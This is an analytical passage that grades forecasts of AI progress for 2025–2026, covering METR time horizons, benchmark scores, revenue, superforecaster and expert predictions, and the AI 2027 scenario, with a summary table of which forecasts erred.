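Forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where gains slowed sooner than they expected. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 71.7% just before the year began, and some respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions kept scores near 80%, because 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model.

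Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was several months old. The correct base was about $6.4 billion. The threefold growth that optimistic respondents assumed would have raised that to $19 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents also underestimated some risks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. They gave 60% and 65% chances that it would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and it raised both.

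### Forecasts of the time horizon

Some people expected much faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments, which had seemed reasonably compelling, that the horizon would jump to eight hours by August as labs scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5.

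Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too low. In January 2026 the record horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of a figure below 40, in case the trend had sped up. In February METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The record had more than doubled within six weeks, and about one more doubling would bring it to Cotra's year-end median. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative.

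The new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That may prove too high. If the horizon was about 40 hours on November 20 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours on December 31. The January forecast was wrong mainly because Cotra relied on the trend since 2019 rather than the steeper trend since 2023.

Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, have also underestimated AI progress. *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated article that credits a social media post by @emollick, reports that in early May they predicted the longest 80% horizon would reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos reached that level in late May.

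Mythos Preview, the model that met the forecast, already existed when the superforecasters made their prediction. Anthropic had used it internally since February and announced it on April 7. The superforecasters' error was therefore a smaller failure of foresight than it seems, because they misjudged how well an existing model would do on METR's tasks, not how much AI would progress in seven months.

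This single measurement also reveals little about the shape of the curve. If *AI 2027*'s forecast is counted from April 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours by June 2026, while doublings that each take 10% less time than the last give 2.9 hours. Both projections are slightly below the reported three to four hours, and they differ from each other by less than the usual error in METR's estimates.

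Forecasts in an older tournament were much further off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

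Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a more extreme forecast, which can soon be tested. It predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. METR's figure of about a week doesn't contradict the forecast, because METR's suite covers a broader range of tasks.

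### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it contains many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, but treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August the AI Futures Project had revised the overall figure to 70–90%. Its biggest error was expecting much more public concern about AI than there was. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey made the same mistake. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened.

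In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speedup implied by METR's assessment was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress was behind the scenario on most other measures, but the speedup matters most to its conclusion. They were grading a scenario they had written, though others can repeat the calculation using their published estimates.

Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved later, to late 2029, by the time of the December 2025 model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but it makes the group's record harder to score, because for most dates the group has by now forecast both an earlier and a later arrival.

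### Which forecasts erred, and how

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2035 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2030 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Its own pace of progress | 70–90% of that pace by August 2026 | Too fast |
| Jump described by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | Too fast |
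| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | 8 hours by mid-2026 | 12 hours in February | Too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too slow |
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | Ceiling of about 200 minutes | 12 hours in February | Too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Probably too fast |
| Superforecasters, May 2026 | 3–4 hours at 80% by end of 2026 | Reached in May | Too slow |

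Forecasts based on general judgment or the long-run trend have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, while forecasts that assumed a sudden jump or a rapid series of breakthroughs have mostly overestimated it. Extrapolations from the most recent two or three years have been the most accurate, but few people published one in advance, and it is easy to pick the right starting year in hindsight.

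The table has nine rows but far fewer independent tests. Six of them use METR's time horizons. The same model, Opus 4.6, overtook Schrittwieser's forecast and the S-curve, and made Cotra's January forecast look too low. Its interval was so wide that its true horizon could have been below Schrittwieser's eight hours. (Mythos Preview's whole interval was above eight hours, so that forecast probably came true by mid-2026 in any case.)

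The survey for 2025 has the same problem. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, probably because they partly measure the same underlying ability. The success of reasoning models could alone explain most of the underestimates in both sets of forecasts. A forecaster who foresaw it would have looked skilled on a dozen questions because of one correct prediction.

Forecasters' accuracy over one year has not shown whose long-range view is better. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Those who expected them later were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.
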